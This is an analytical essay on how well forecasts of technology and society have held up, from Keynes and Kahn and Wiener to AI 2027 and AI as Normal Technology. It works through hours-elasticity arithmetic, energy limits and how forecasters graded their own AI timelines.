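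Less than two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and expected its effects on the economy and society to take decades. Companies have to turn new AI methods into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. There are limits to how fast each step can happen, so faster progress in the laboratory doesn't bring equally fast change outside it.

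### Guesses about behaviour

Keynes guessed how people would respond to higher incomes, and Hanson's forecast in *The Age of Em* depends on several similar guesses. The economist Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that the book's reasoning was not very rigorous. His main example was whose brains would be copied. He thought people would copy the most robot-like individuals and treat them as slaves, which would make at least 90 per cent of the book's details wrong.

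Hanson responded by asking how his accuracy would rank against tenured social scientists given the same task, with simple standard theories as the benchmark. Caplan replied, again on Econlib, that he would put Hanson at about the 20th percentile, and that there is no standard theory of which people would be emulated. Hanson's benchmark is the right kind because it measures skill rather than requiring perfection. But nobody has given the professors this task, so Caplan's percentile is also a guess.

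Forecasts of a shorter working week are closer to Keynes's. Schawbel (2026), in *AI will not give you Fridays off*, disputes statements by the banker Jamie Dimon and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates that AI could bring a two- or three-day week. The hours elasticity, which measures how hours have responded to rising pay, allows a rough check. Suppose pay per hour rose tenfold from its 2011 level, when the average British worker put in 1,641 hours a year:

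at the observed elasticity: 1,641 × 10^(−0.19) ≈ 1,060 hours

at the elasticities Keynes's forecast implied: 1,641 × 10^(−0.35) ≈ 730 hours, or 1,641 × 10^(−0.45) ≈ 580 hours

At the observed elasticity, a tenfold rise in pay would reduce work to about 20 hours a week over the whole year, or two and a half eight-hour days. Dimon and Gates would then be roughly right, but the rise would take about 90 years if pay grew as fast as British output per hour did from 1931 to 2011. If hours responded to pay as weakly as they did from 1971 to 2011, they would fall only to about 1,220 a year.

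None of these figures applies if AI lowers wages. The elasticity describes people whose pay rose roughly in line with their output, but pay does not always keep up. IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that real wages stagnated in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution while output per worker rose. If pay halved, the formula would predict a longer working year of about 1,870 hours. But employers might not want those extra hours when machines were undercutting workers, and many people might find no work at all.

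The figures also fail if income no longer comes from work. In Boppart and Krusell's model, with the same settings as before (φ = 1), the hours a person chooses are proportional to

pay per hour × consumption^(−σ)

After the tenfold rise in hourly pay, someone working 1,060 hours a year consumes about 6.5 times as much as before. If his hourly pay had not risen, but a dividend from AI companies let him consume the same amount, an hour of work would earn him a tenth as much. He would then work a tenth as long, or 106 hours a year, which is about two hours a week.

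The real figure would probably be higher, because the model ignores the satisfaction and company that people get from a job. Still, the worker with a dividend is in much the same position as the English gentlemen who may have misled Keynes. If most people lived on income from machines, hours could fall below even the fifteen a week that Keynes forecast. A falling labour share doesn't determine whether people would receive such an income, which is a political question.

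Other writers have returned to Keynes's essay because of AI. Stella (2026), in *Why Are We Still Working This Hard?*, calculates that American businesses now need sixteen hours of work to produce what took forty in 1973, freeing twenty-four hours. Yet hours worked per head of population rose by 10 per cent. By her account, the gains from eighteen of the twenty-four hours never went into ordinary workers' pay. If the other six count as a pay rise, that pay rose by a factor of 40 ÷ 34, or about 18 per cent. At the observed elasticity, this would shorten a forty-hour week by little more than an hour. Applying the elasticity to output instead would give a fall of more than six hours.

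*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) blames Keynes's miss on a coordination failure in which workers and firms compete by working longer, although all of them could afford to work less. The economist Dean Baker is more hopeful, arguing in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang* (2026) that even a massive surge in productivity need not cause mass unemployment, because societies can shorten the working week and year. His arithmetic is right, but the British record suggests that people left to themselves would take only about a fifth of the gain as free time. A government that relied on shorter hours to protect jobs would therefore probably have to secure them by law or by agreement with unions.

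### Political shocks

Kahn and Wiener excluded revolutions from their projection and assumed that the Soviet Union would survive in every variation. *AI 2027* is vulnerable to a similar error because, as Nardo (2026) observes in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, it treats the political response to AI as an input from outside its model and so doesn't try to predict it. The scenario had China centralising its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

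Nardo finds the same weakness in "What 2026 Looks Like", which Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves, then AI agents, and roughly how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would take. He also expected a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological networks, but the propaganda was milder than he feared and the internet did not divide. One forecaster's record is a small sample, but like the larger studies, it shows technology being forecast more accurately than its social effects.

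Kokotajlo and colleagues respond that a concrete scenario can depict only one of many possible futures. They also wrote two endings, including a slowdown. This is a better precaution than Kahn and Wiener's eight variations because the endings differ over a political decision that could change everything after it. However, both endings follow the same path up to that decision, so an earlier political shock would upset both.

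The team's most recent forecast dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, but the team is urging companies to pause. If companies do pause, evaluators should treat those dates as untested.

### Limits and trends fixed in advance

The World3 modellers fixed the world's stock of resources before running the model. Narayanan and Kapoor have similarly proposed limits on what AI can do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they repeat a prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

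Scott Alexander, one of the *AI 2027* team, objected that evolution had no reason to give humans the best possible forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of the uncertainty about an election is irreducible and that good forecasters with simple tools can already predict nearly everything that is predictable, so the limit on forecasting doesn't come from human biology. They accept that better data will shift this limit.

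This is a fair reply on elections but a weaker one on persuasion, because irreducible uncertainty puts no comparable limit on how persuasive an argument can be. To the pair's credit, both predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, fixed a trend instead. They used system dynamics, the method behind World3, to model energy supply and demand, and set the growth of AI's demand from outside the model. Counting the deuterium in seawater as fuel for fusion, they put the Earth's non-renewable energy at about 25 billion years of present use. The formula that Meadows and colleagues applied to minerals then gives

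growth of 3 per cent a year: ln(0.03 × 25 billion + 1) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 680 years

growth of 15 per cent a year: ln(0.15 × 25 billion + 1) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 150 years

The second line applies AI's growth rate to all energy use, but AI used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith expect AI to consume as much electricity as all other uses combined by about 2050. At their own growth rates of 15 per cent a year for AI and 2.9 per cent for electricity in general, this would happen in about 2059. If AI's demand grew by 10 per cent a year, it would happen in about 2083.

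They acknowledge that their inputs are uncertain, but argue that errors in their estimates of the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium would not change their conclusion. They are right about the stocks, since indefinite growth must meet a physical limit. But the date when it does depends on how fast demand grows and for how long, which are assumptions in the model.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues draw on both Keynes and *The Limits to Growth*. They warn that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth could greatly increase environmental damage, because producers tend to use gains in efficiency to make more goods. They also compare five scenarios for world output per head up to 2050, which range from human extinction to an intelligence explosion. They explain that the scenarios differ so much largely because AI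 researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. Much of the apparent dispute about economics therefore comes from the two groups' different starting assumptions about the technology.

### Confidence and accuracy

Kahn and Wiener were far too confident in their hundred predicted innovations. It is unusually easy to check *AI 2027* for the same overconfidence, because its team publishes probabilities and grades its own forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first year with what happened.

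| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The coding score was 72 per cent when they made their forecast, which missed by 10.5 points. A forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 points, so their forecast's skill against that baseline was about −3.2. Their revenue forecast was much more accurate, though slightly too low.

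Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress on measurable quantities at about 65 per cent of the pace they had forecast. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75 per cent on new data. In November METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put events five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance.

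Lifland and colleagues admitted that the model had been wrong. They listed possible causes but reached no strong conclusion about which was responsible. They now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

One surprise of this size doesn't prove overconfidence, since events with a 4 per cent chance should happen one time in 25. METR's estimate is also rough. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3, and the low end implies that AI accounts for a factor of only about 1.2.

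The team has also changed its dates repeatedly, moving them later during 2025. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *AI 2027* would have seemed too fast to a reader who graded it in February and too slow to one who graded it on METR's figure in November. As with the Simon–Ehrlich bet on metal prices, the result depends heavily on when the test ends.

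Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities, so their overconfidence can't be measured in this way. They described what they considered the median outcome and declined to write scenarios for particular years, which they think make sense only to people who expect superintelligence. They concede that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. METR's estimate is directly relevant to that concession.

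### Progress in capability and in use

The record doesn't support discounting forecasts of what AI will be able to do by the same standard amount as other AI forecasts. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computing and communication were their most accurate by a wide margin, so a reader in 1967 who discounted their whole list equally would have made those forecasts less accurate.

Recent evidence also counts against discounting all forecasts equally. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well.

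Some measures fell short of expectations. In the survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI analysed with two partner organisations, respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on the coding test by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Discounting their forecasts would have made the one for the test score more accurate but the one for revenue less accurate.

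The use of AI has spread more slowly than its abilities have grown. O'Neill and colleagues report that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every seven months. But Narayanan and Kapoor noted in their 2025 guide that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, less than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. GPT-5 then raised the share sharply by switching to such models automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor also cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent in 2023. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) describes the adoption of generative AI as entirely ordinary.

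These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, but they are weak evidence against *AI 2027*, because in that scenario the decisive changes happen inside a few AI companies before most other firms have adapted. For the same reason, faster research at Anthropic doesn't refute the claim that farms, hospitals and law firms will change slowly. The two forecasts will conflict more directly if AI systems can do all office work within a few years. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that such systems will exist before 2028. If they exist and most firms still take decades to use them, both forecasts will have been partly right.

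### Can industrial-era cases inform forecasts of a different society?

All the older forecasts concerned societies in which people did nearly all the work that required thought. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether this will remain true. If AI comes to do everything a human can do, but better, then almost by definition no jobs will be left. On this view, the earlier move of displaced farm workers into factories is no guide, because those workers still had abilities that machines lacked.

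The conclusion isn't quite true by definition. In Restrepo's model, even if machines can do every job, their owners may have more valuable uses for the computing power, which would leave people the jobs that aren't worth automating. But such an economy would be very unlike Keynes's, because its growth would no longer depend on workers.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, however, argue in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that the expectation of a sudden break with human history grew out of 1990s science fiction. They doubt that AGI would produce a bureaucracy without people. If they are right, courts, ministries and companies will limit how quickly AI changes society, as they did with earlier technologies.

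Both sides have a point because the record contains two kinds of evidence. The hours elasticity was measured among people who lived mainly on wages, and it could lose its meaning if people's income came from elsewhere. Overconfidence and the assumption that the recent past will continue are habits of forecasters, and forecasting a new technology doesn't by itself remove them.

The best-known cases are few, and their errors were in different directions. Keynes overestimated how much working hours would fall, while post-war economists underestimated growth in East Asia. These errors are a good reason to widen the range of outcomes in a forecast of an AI society, but they don't show whether the central estimate is too high or too low.
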